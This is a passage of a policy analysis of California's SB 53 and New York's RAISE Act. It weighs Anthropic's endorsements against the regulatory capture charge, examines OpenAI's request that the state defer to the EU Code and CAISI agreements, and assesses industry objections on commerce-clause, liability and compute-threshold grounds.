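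The rewrite kept some of what Clark disliked, including the 72-hour deadline and multi-million-dollar fines for repeat violations, and Anthropic evidently decided it could accept both. It met most of Clark's complaints, but that does not prove Anthropic asked Hochul for the changes. Heck's statement came too late to help the bill pass, so it is weaker evidence of commitment than the endorsement in California.

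### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he was replying to a post by Clark, and that he blamed Anthropic above all others for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks meant that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, shutting out start-ups and open-source models.

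Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Amodei (2025) answered the accusation in full a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He repeated that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He noted that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He rejected the argument that state rules would give China the lead, saying that sales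 of American chips to Chinese data centres were the real danger.

The exemption is the best part of this answer, although Amodei overstated it. Frontier developers below the threshold still have some lighter duties under the law, while a start-up that only builds products on somebody else's model has none. Bores had given Clark nearly the same reply in June, when Anthropic was the one worrying about smaller companies. The point about customers is weaker, since a company can welcome start-ups as customers and still not want them as rivals.

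The exemption Anthropic published in July also differed from the one in SB 53. Anthropic suggested covering companies with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The spending test would have covered a laboratory that spent heavily but had no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. Amodei's statement shows that Anthropic wanted an exemption for smaller companies, but not who asked for SB 53's $500 million threshold.

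A narrower version of Sacks's charge is harder to dismiss. A law modelled on Anthropic's existing practice costs Anthropic less than it costs a large competitor that had been doing less, and Anthropic gains when its competitors have to bear costs it already bears. Anthropic acknowledged this when it asked for a level playing field. But those competitors have at least $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic gains only because they have to disclose more, which is the law's purpose.

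After SB 53 passed, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group behind the law, as its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment will not calm Anthropic's critics, but its timing makes it weak evidence of how the group reached its advice.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei replied, as Kahn reported, that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", where models would wait in line for approval. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an official to approve a model before release, so this objection to licensing does not apply to them. Kahn accepted that large companies usually find rules easier to follow, but pointed to the more than 3,000 restaurants in San Francisco as evidence that a regulated industry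 can stay competitive.

### Was the endorsement cheap?

People who want stricter laws, by contrast, complain that Anthropic backed SB 53 only when the bill required almost nothing new of the company. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic "already does" what the bill requires. The bill also may not have needed Anthropic's support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, wrote in August that SB 53 had a good chance of becoming law, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. When Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a later bill in Illinois, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* inferred that neither expected compliance to be burdensome.

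In Anthropic's defence, although it endorsed the bill late, its July proposal already included published safety frameworks, system cards and a ban on lying about compliance. Clark said when Newsom signed the law that the company had worked with Senator Wiener on it. The endorsement also had some value to Wiener, because business groups were still fighting the bill and KQED thought that Anthropic's support might help persuade Newsom, who had vetoed the previous one. Anthropic's position also hurt it politically, as Sacks attacked the company over state regulation while it held a $200 million agreement with the Department of War.

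The complaint has more force given the bills that Anthropic did not endorse. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would both have let a state penalise a company for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only cautious support and took no position on the June RAISE Act. Its critics add that in 2024 it asked Wiener to limit SB 1047's enforcement to cases where harm had happened or was imminent, and that it withheld formal support even after he had granted most of its requests. Anthropic supported SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which both leave the decision to release a model with the company. When Wiener said in September that it can be hard to tell where AI companies will come down on safety but "Never Anthropic", he was being generous about its record on his earlier bill.

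Anthropic says it made these choices because the science of testing is too young for binding standards. A less charitable explanation is that it does not want a state to have a say over its releases. Both explanations predict the same choices on the 2024 and 2025 bills, so Anthropic's later positions are a better test. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that transparency alone was no longer sufficient, and the Illinois bill Anthropic endorsed that year requires outside audits. Those audits check whether a company keeps its own promises, which is a weaker requirement than a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

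## OpenAI's case for state rules that defer to federal and European ones

OpenAI set out its position in a letter to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025, four weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane did not name SB 53, but he most likely had it in mind when he wrote that the Code's requirements were "similar to many being contemplated in California".

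OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and had already committed to working with the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If California had agreed to Lehane's proposal, OpenAI would have complied with SB 53 from the law's first day without doing anything more for the state.

### The arguments in the letter

Lehane mainly argued that California should build on commitments companies had already made in Washington and Brussels, not duplicate them with its own slightly different version. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could become a patchwork that slowed innovation without making anyone safer. In the letter, OpenAI requested less than it had in March, when it asked the federal government to preempt state laws.

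He also argued that federal bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is true, and Newsom's 2024 veto message cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks (the institute is now called CAISI). But under SB 53, developers test their own models and publish a summary of the results, so California doesn't have to test any.

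Lehane wanted California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily. He warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which OpenAI blamed for making housing much harder to build. The comparison fits SB 53 badly, because CEQA requires a review before a project can go ahead and lets opponents sue to block it. SB 53 requires no approval before a release, and only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties. When Lehane wrote, the bill already exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from most of its duties, and legislators soon raised that figure to $500 million.

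Lehane's last argument in the letter was that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws, so inconsistent state rules would burden only their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry hampered by regulation. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the burden, which he did not estimate. OpenAI already published a safety framework and system cards, so SB 53 probably would not have held it back much.

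### What the Code and a CAISI agreement require

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with those rules. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. The Code's safety chapter applies to models that the Act treats as posing a systemic risk. By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The law firm Steptoe considers the EU's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation to SB 53.

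CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and has no regulatory power. Companies that sign an agreement with it let its staff test their models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The agreements are voluntary, and a company can leave.

The table sets both alternatives against the text of SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement |
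|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, with justified redactions | Send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | No duty |
| Report on a new model | Publish it at or before release | Send it to the AI Office; publish a summary on the same condition | No duty |
| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary, normally every three months | No separate regular summary | No duty |
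| Serious incidents | Tell the state within 15 days; theft of model weights counts only if somebody is hurt | Tell the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; theft of weights counts by itself | No duty |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Use outside evaluators, with some exceptions | CAISI tests the model |
| Release of a risky model | The developer decides | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria | The developer decides |
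| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; employees can sue | Non-retaliation is one sign of a healthy safety culture | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### Harmonisation or substitution?

OpenAI's best answer to its critics is that the Code is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It requires outside testing, covers stolen model weights even before anyone is hurt, and commits developers to hold back models whose risks they judge unacceptable. A developer that actually follows the Code arguably does more for safety than SB 53 requires. The AI Act also has much larger fines, up to $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. According to Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI,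 considered SB 53's penalties weak even compared with the EU's. The European Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, but SB 53 was not yet in force either.

Lehane asked California to accept a developer's signature on the Code, not to check whether the developer followed it. If a company signed the Code and then ignored it, California would have had to wait for the European Commission to act. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) made the proposal sound stricter than it was by describing it as covering any company that "complied with" federal or international frameworks.

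*The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a blog essay, is the most detailed public criticism of the letter. It misquotes Lehane in several places, but its central distinction between harmonisation and substitution holds for what he actually wrote. Harmonisation means aligning definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each government keeps its own power to enforce. Lehane used "harmonisation" to mean substitution, in which one government's rules replace another's and the second government can no longer enforce its own.

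The biggest loss to Californians from letting developers follow the Code instead of SB 53 would have been public information. Under the Code, developers send most of what SB 53 makes public to a regulator in Brussels, and whether they also publish it depends largely on whether publication is judged necessary. Outside researchers, journalists and customers could then lose access to documents that SB 53 guarantees them, even if the developer complied fully with the Code.

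Lehane's proposal would also leave a gap for models released in the United States but not in Europe. The AI Act would generally not apply to such a model, because the developer has not put it on the EU market, but the developer's signature on the Code would still satisfy California. The model could reach Californians without a published risk assessment, and neither California nor the EU could penalise the company for the omission.

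The CAISI half of the proposal is much harder to defend, and OpenAI's best answer supports only the other half. nomadsvagabonds pointed out that CAISI agreements arrange particular tests, that the results need not be public, and that California cannot enforce the agreements. They contain nothing like SB 53's framework, incident reports or whistleblower protections. Lehane asked California to accept either the Code or a federal agreement, so a company that found the Code too demanding could have refused to sign it and qualified through CAISI alone.

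The critics were also right that there was no federal safety law for California to align with. Deferring to the federal government therefore meant relying on voluntary testing. nomadsvagabonds agreed that a strong federal framework would be better than a patchwork, but thought OpenAI should have been campaigning for one with public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

Lehane could have made the narrower request that California accept a framework or report written for the EU, provided that the company published it and the Attorney General could still enforce it. SB 53 already comes close to this. It lets a developer put its transparency report inside a system card, and it does not stop a company from using one safety framework for both California and Europe. Companies can therefore avoid most of the duplication that OpenAI complained about.

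### What SB 53 gave OpenAI

The part of SB 53 closest to Lehane's proposal is the deemed compliance clause, which lets a developer follow a federal incident reporting standard in place of California's. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal document only if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, although the reports need not go to California. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

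A developer that wants to use the federal route must declare this to the Office. It then counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation.

This met very little of Lehane's request, as a comparison with his wording shows:

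| What Lehane asked for | What the clause allows |
|---|---|
| Recognition of the EU Code | Federal documents only |
| Recognition of an agreement with a federal agency | A law, regulation or guidance document with incident reporting standards |
| Compliance with the state's requirements in general | Compliance with the incident reporting section only |
| Compliance on signing | Compliance only while the developer meets the standard |

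An agreement between CAISI and one company would almost certainly not qualify, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance and does not require the company to report incidents. When Newsom signed SB 53, no federal law required frontier developers to do so, so the Office had nothing obvious to designate.

Other parts of SB 53 defer to outside rules in smaller ways. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and adopt a federal definition where doing so is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

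SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a CAISI agreement counted as such a contract and barred a company from publishing certain test results, the company could probably omit them from its transparency report. That would rarely change much, because SB 53 already allows redactions for national security.

Lehane had more success with his request to spare smaller developers, because of the higher revenue threshold. OpenAI was far too large to benefit. The letter may have helped, but many others, including Anthropic, had asked for the same thing. It is also unclear who asked for the federal clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the clause in its summary of the bill but did not list it among the changes made to address opposition.

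OpenAI nevertheless welcomed the signed law. It told news outlets that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", as Nolan reported. That is a generous description of the clause, which covers one duty and depends on a federal standard that did not yet exist. OpenAI also did not mention Europe in the quoted statement, although the EU Code had been half of its proposal. The company probably preferred praising the part of the law it liked to complaining about a law it could no longer change.

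### Did OpenAI oppose the bill?

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said in October 2025 that the company had not opposed the bill and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder. He was responding to criticism of a subpoena that OpenAI had served on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that co-sponsored the bill. After OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company "once fought" the law.

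The formal record supports Kwon. OpenAI is not on the Assembly committee's list of opponents or among the eight opposing organisations named in a Senate floor analysis as of 9 September. But those lists would not necessarily include a company that approached the governor, as Lehane did for OpenAI.

OpenAI has stated its position on other bills much more plainly. In August 2024 Kwon publicly criticised SB 1047, arguing that it could slow progress and drive companies out of California, and that regulation should be left to the federal government (TechYes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). Its 2026 letter to Newsom about a bill on children and companion chatbots (OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119*) had "SUPPORT" in the subject line. Lehane's letter about frontier safety did not name or take a side on any bill, which looks deliberate. This let OpenAI ask for a way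 around SB 53 while truthfully saying that it had not opposed the bill.

Evidence of private lobbying comes mainly from interviews. In May 2026, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that California and New York had passed their laws after "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists". Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047. He is well informed but not neutral, given the subpoena and his organisation's part in the bill. Lehane described the lobbying more favourably, saying that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the two laws through the governors. A lobbyist has reasons to exaggerate his influence, and Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

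Neither man's account links OpenAI to a particular amendment. Legislators made the first cuts to SB 53 on 29 August, eighteen days after the letter, and more a week later. Senator Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions about the changes. He said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with the trade association TechNet. The newspaper reported no similar detail about OpenAI, and Wiener's staff would not say who had been involved in individual edits.

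Lobbying filings would not settle the question either. Companies that employ lobbyists in California must report every quarter which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. A filing that listed SB 53 would therefore show only that OpenAI lobbied on the bill, which Lehane has more or less confirmed.

OpenAI did not register or declare opposition to SB 53, but it asked the governor for an exemption that would have excused it from nearly everything in the bill, and it lobbied his office to shape the result. It is fair to say that OpenAI sought to weaken the bill without formally opposing it. It is therefore wrong to call the company a leading opponent, and misleading to say only that it never opposed the bill.

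### OpenAI and Governor Hochul

In New York, OpenAI wanted the governor to copy SB 53, the California law it had tried to avoid. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had watered down the RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it closely with California's framework. Lehane said OpenAI had worked through both governors' offices because that is where "the proverbial buck stops", though he did not describe any particular meeting or letter. He also said Newsom and Hochul had been especially sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would deprive their states of some of the gains from AI. Hochul's spokespeople did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

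Neither man gave a date, but the lobbying that Calvin described probably took place mainly between 29 September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, and 9 December, when Hochul sent legislators a draft built from its wording. Before Newsom signed, OpenAI could not have asked Hochul to match an enacted California law. Calvin's account fits the Axios report that unnamed AI companies wanted the bill to follow SB 53 more closely. There is good evidence that OpenAI pressed for alignment, but weaker evidence that its pressure decided the matter, since venture capitalists and trade associations were also lobbying against the June bill.

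OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to let it bypass rules similar to SB 53's, but by the autumn it had to comply with SB 53 anyway, which gave it a clear reason to prefer the same wording in New York. Lapowsky noted that repeating California's requirements there would be largely redundant for large developers, except that a second attorney general could punish violations. The June version of the RAISE Act would have added the release ban and much larger fines, so a copy of SB 53 was the least burdensome outcome for OpenAI short of a veto.

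When Hochul signed the act on 19 December, Lehane told the New York Times that a single national standard set by federal legislation was still the best approach. But he called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hochul had by then agreed to replace most of the bill legislators had passed in June, so he was praising the amended version. Five months later he was presenting matching state laws as a deliberate strategy, which he called "reverse federalism". Calvin doubted there had been much of a plan at the time, telling Politico that OpenAI's state lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" until it endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026.

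## The case against separate state laws, and where Meta and Google stood

Trade associations and investors made most of the public case against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The most prominent investor was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. The opponents argued that individual states should not govern a national market, that developers cannot control what other people do with their models, that computing power is a poor measure of risk, and that nobody had shown a need for the laws. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI said very little in public about either bill.

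### One state and a national market

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent of states taking the lead in governing the national AI market. He predicted "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups could not afford to follow, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. In another statement, McCune granted that the law had "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups but objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

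McCune was right to emphasize precedent, because SB 53's thresholds mean that it requires little of start-ups. The patchwork he feared will arise only if many states pass conflicting laws about frontier models. a16z's *The Evidence Gap* reports that lawmakers in 45 states had introduced over 1,500 AI-related bills by March 2026, but that total covers AI bills of every kind, including bills on subjects such as deepfakes that do not conflict with SB 53.

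The sponsors of the RAISE Act agreed that a federal law would be better. But State Senator Gounardes told Transformer that Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Assemblymember Bores said the best version of the law was "one that exists".

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that such laws might be unconstitutional. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay for the firm, applied two of the doctrine's rules to the RAISE Act. A state may not regulate conduct entirely outside its borders, and it may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local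 benefits.

In the leading recent case, in 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from animals kept in cruel conditions, although the ban affected farmers in other states. The Court pointed out that a farmer could change all his production, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that an AI developer may have none of these choices. If a developer in Washington State publishes a model's weights, anybody can download them and offer a service in New York, even if the developer forbids it.

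This is a good argument against the release ban in the June version of the RAISE Act. If New York's Attorney General had won an injunction against an openly released model, people in every other state would probably have lost access to it too. But the argument is a poor one against SB 53, because that law never blocks a release and a company can publish the same safety framework in every state.

The appellate lawyers in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained* were more cautious than the firm's essay. One of them, Paul Mezzina, said that after the pork case a state law is not invalid just because it has practical effects in other states. The American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, concedes the same point. Mezzina thought courts look for extreme cases, such as an Iowa ban on 65-foot trailers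 that other Midwestern states allowed. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it disrupted traffic across the region and the claimed safety benefit was far-fetched.

Another panellist, Allon Kedem, noted that a company can sometimes block users by location, which makes it easier to obey different state rules. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review argues that the Supreme Court has increasingly recognised this ability in recent decisions. But Kedem accepted that a developer of open models may be unable to block users this way.

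A third lawyer, William Jay, warned that even a disclosure law may forbid a company to market a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork in one state. The June RAISE Act came close to this. It required a developer to publish its safety plan "before deploying" a model, and it covered any model that operated even partly in New York. A company that launched a model in Texas on Monday and in New York on Friday would arguably have needed to publish the plan by Monday. SB 53 has no clause limiting it to California, so its wording may reach further, although a court could read it more narrowly.

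Perault and Ramaswamy overstated their case against the RAISE Act. They imagined a plaintiff in New York getting an open model blocked, but the bill created no private right to sue, so only the Attorney General could have brought such a case. They warned that every open-source developer would have to comply with the state proposals, but the RAISE Act applied only to those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. They also wrote that nothing in the bill strengthened protection against harmful uses of AI, yet later in the essay they described its ban on releasing dangerous models as a bigger threat to start-ups than the cost of compliance.

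In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, NetChoice's policy director, Hedger (2025), argued that the RAISE Act compelled speech. Hedger relied on a 2024 ruling in which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that made websites give opinions on the harms their designs might cause. That court's rulings bind federal courts in California but not in New York, so the precedent threatens SB 53 more than the RAISE Act. A company describing its own tests is mostly stating facts, and a duty to do that is easier to defend than a duty to give opinions, but a summary of catastrophic risks is closer to the opinions the California law required.

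### Did the RAISE Act make developers liable for other people's misuse?

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an openly released model. Once the developer has published them, it cannot recall the copies. It also cannot monitor how people use the model or suspend their accounts, as the developer of a closed model can.

The AI Alliance (2025), an association of companies and universities that promotes open AI, told New York's legislative leaders on 10 June 2025 that the RAISE Act would make developers of open models liable for harms they could not prevent. It predicted that the bill would effectively ban large open models in New York and that start-ups would lose free models they depended on. A week earlier, CCIA (2025) had compared a developer to an engine maker, writing that if a mechanic alters an engine and the car explodes, the mechanic is to blame.

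CCIA also objected to a clause on contracts. Open-source licences usually make users accept responsibility for what they do with the software, and CCIA said the bill would void those terms. Its letter addressed an earlier version of the bill than the one legislators passed. The table compares the New York State Senate's earlier print with the final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

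| | Earlier print | Version passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When harm by another person counts as the developer's | The developer's activities made the harm substantially easier or more likely | The activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm |
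| Contracts that shift liability to users | Void, for liability arising from a violation of the act | No such clause |
| Private lawsuits | No express bar | No private right to sue under the act |
| Blaming somebody else | No clause | The developer may argue that another person or factor was responsible |

Suppose a terrorist group uses an open model to help make a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under the earlier print, the deaths would count as critical harm from the developer's activities if the model had made the attack substantially easier. Under the final version, the Attorney General would also have to show that the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and that the developer could reasonably have prevented it or made it less harmful.

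Even after such deaths, the Attorney General would need to prove that the developer had broken one of the act's rules, for example by releasing the model without appropriate safeguards. The fine for a first violation could not exceed $10 million, however many people had died. The victims' families could not sue under the act, though they would keep any claims under other laws. But the Attorney General could act before any attack, because the act banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

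The AI Alliance and CCIA were therefore wrong to say the bill made developers liable for whatever other people did. A developer could be punished for failing to guard against misuse that it should have foreseen. Mowshowitz (2025), a supporter of the bill who read it clause by clause in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, concluded that any developer who met all the conditions for responsibility had made a serious mistake. Hedger compared the bill to blaming a software company when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter on a word processor, but the bill covered only disasters caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

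Both letters make more sense as complaints about uncertainty. The AI Alliance wrote a day after the final print appeared, and it did address the new test. It objected that foreseeing and preventing downstream harm were "untested" ideas. Courts have long used both in negligence cases, but they had little experience applying them to AI models. Hedger made a similar complaint about "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce". A company deciding whether to publish a model would have had to guess how a judge might read those terms.

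CCIA kept objecting to the contract clause after legislators had removed it. In a press release on 17 June, CCIA (2025) said that the bill would eliminate the legal protections developers use. CCIA (2026) repeated the complaint in a letter to a New York Senate committee seven months after the clause was removed. Its original objection was also too broad, because the clause had covered only liability for breaking the act. An ordinary licence that made users responsible for other harm would have remained valid.

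The final bill was still harder on open models than on closed ones. A developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place and test whether other people could misuse or modify the model. Since users can often remove an open model's safeguards, a company might be able to safely offer a very capable model through its own website but not to publish the weights. The bill made some allowance for open models by limiting its cybersecurity duties to models "within the large developer's control". For the most dangerous models, though, the AI Alliance was probably right to expect a ban on open release.

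Whether such a ban is a fault depends on how dangerous the model is. A developer cannot undo an open release, which is also a good reason to check the model carefully beforehand. When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes (2025) asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. His comparison describes the bill better than CCIA's mechanic analogy does, because carmakers do not pay for every crash but must install seatbelts since crashes are foreseeable.

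The objection has much less force against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, since neither bans the release of a risky model. The remaining concern is drafting. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) objects that SB 53 does not specify whether a developer's duties extend to a model that an unaffiliated party has substantially modified. That is a reasonable request for clarity, and California could address it without dropping its safety frameworks.

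### Is computing power a bad proxy for risk?

The AI Alliance considered the RAISE Act obsolete before legislators had voted on it. The Alliance called the amount of computing used in training "a bad proxy for actual risk". Developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will miss more and more of them.

The threshold covered very few models at the time. In June 2025, Mowshowitz used estimates by the research group Epoch AI and thought that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only model above 10^26 operations. The June bill's cost threshold narrowed its coverage further, but its clause on distilled models covered some smaller models, which partly addressed the objection.

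But both laws use the computing-power threshold only to decide which companies must assess their models for risk. Computing power is useful for this because a company can estimate it before training begins. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but every developer would first have to test its models to find out whether the law applied.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with the opponents' concern for start-ups. If small models can be dangerous, the obvious remedy is a law that covers more of them, and therefore more small companies. CCIA criticised both bills for focusing on large developers and ignoring smaller ones, but in May it had signed a joint industry letter that said the RAISE Act would disproportionately burden "upstart model developers".

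Andreessen Horowitz avoided this contradiction by arguing that states should not regulate models of any size. Perault and Ramaswamy wanted states to punish harmful uses, such as fraud and discrimination, within their own borders. Punishment works well for common crimes that each do limited harm, because the state can catch offenders and deter others. But it works badly for an attack that kills hundreds of people, because the attackers may not fear punishment and could never pay for the damage.

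### No urgency and no proven benefit

The Chamber of Progress told Governor Hochul that the RAISE Act lacked a clear rationale, a concrete public benefit and "any demonstrated urgency", as Transformer reported. It had already signed the joint letter of 12 May 2025, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), along with CCIA, NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance and others. The signatories called the bill premature because nobody had shown that its benefits would outweigh compliance costs and lost innovation. They preferred AI safety research, industry best practices and enforcement of existing laws against misuse.

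Some of the letter's other complaints were soon out of date. It objected to audits and to fines that rose with a company's spending on computing, but the final bill had neither. The letter also suggested that developers might need approval before releasing a model, which the final bill did not require.

The opponents had a point about the benefits, since the public arguments for the bill did not estimate how many deaths or how much damage it would prevent. Such an estimate would have been close to guesswork, because no frontier model had caused a disaster of the size the bill described. But the same is true of any precaution against a rare catastrophe, so requiring proof in advance would rule out nearly all such precautions.

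Bores told Transformer that companies had not kept to the spirit of their 2023 safety commitments to the White House, and had released models without publishing safety documents. He wanted the law to set a minimum standard that companies would still have to meet when under pressure to hit quarterly targets or raise money. His account is evidence that voluntary promises were unreliable, but it does not show that publishing a safety plan makes a disaster less likely. That depends on whether companies write good plans and follow them.

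CCIA also warned, in a January 2026 letter, that detailed rules go out of date. It argued that if legislators had written password rules around two-factor authentication, they might have blocked newer and safer methods such as passkeys. The comparison doesn't fit either law, because both let developers choose their own tests and safeguards and require them to review their plans every year.

New York's legislators passed the bill anyway, by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, by Mowshowitz's count. In November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were pressing Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Bores said he had given the leading AI companies a draft about a year before the bill reached her, and that some had replied in detail. He complained that some California venture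 capital groups had declined to suggest changes and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

### Where Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI stood

Meta took no public position on SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Its spokesperson Christopher Sgro then said that the company supported "balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction", according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), an apparent repost of a Politico article. The article also says that Meta had not publicly opposed the bill. But GovTech called Meta and OpenAI "among the largest and most vocal opponents". It cited OpenAI's letter to Newsom but no statement by Meta, and seems to have been referring to the industry's political spending. Politico's account is better supported unless a letter or speech by Meta turns up.

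A company gives up nothing by praising a law that has already passed, so Meta's statement is weak evidence of what it wanted in August. It does show that Meta could accept the final text, or at least saw no advantage in attacking it.

In New York, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, concentrated their lobbying spending on bills such as the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The spending shows that both companies cared about the outcome, but not what they asked for, which may have been a veto, SB 53's wording or smaller changes. Google is not known to have commented publicly on either bill.

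There is even less public record of where Microsoft, Amazon and xAI stood. None registered opposition to SB 53, and Lima-Strong's survey of reactions to the law doesn't quote any of them. They may still have lobbied in private.

| Company | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Associations that opposed one or both bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No registered position; "a positive step" after signing | Lobbied; side unknown | CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet, AI Alliance |
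| Google | No registered position; no known statement | Alphabet lobbied; side unknown | CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet |
| Microsoft | No registered opposition; no known statement | No known statement | Business Software Alliance, TechNet |
| Amazon | No registered opposition; no known statement | No known statement | CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet |
| xAI | No registered opposition; no known statement | No known statement | NetChoice, through its social network X |

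CCIA and TechNet asked for amendments to SB 53 before the final vote. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress then urged Newsom to veto it, Lima-Strong reported. In New York, CCIA and NetChoice asked for a veto of the RAISE Act, and the Business Software Alliance signed the joint letter in May.

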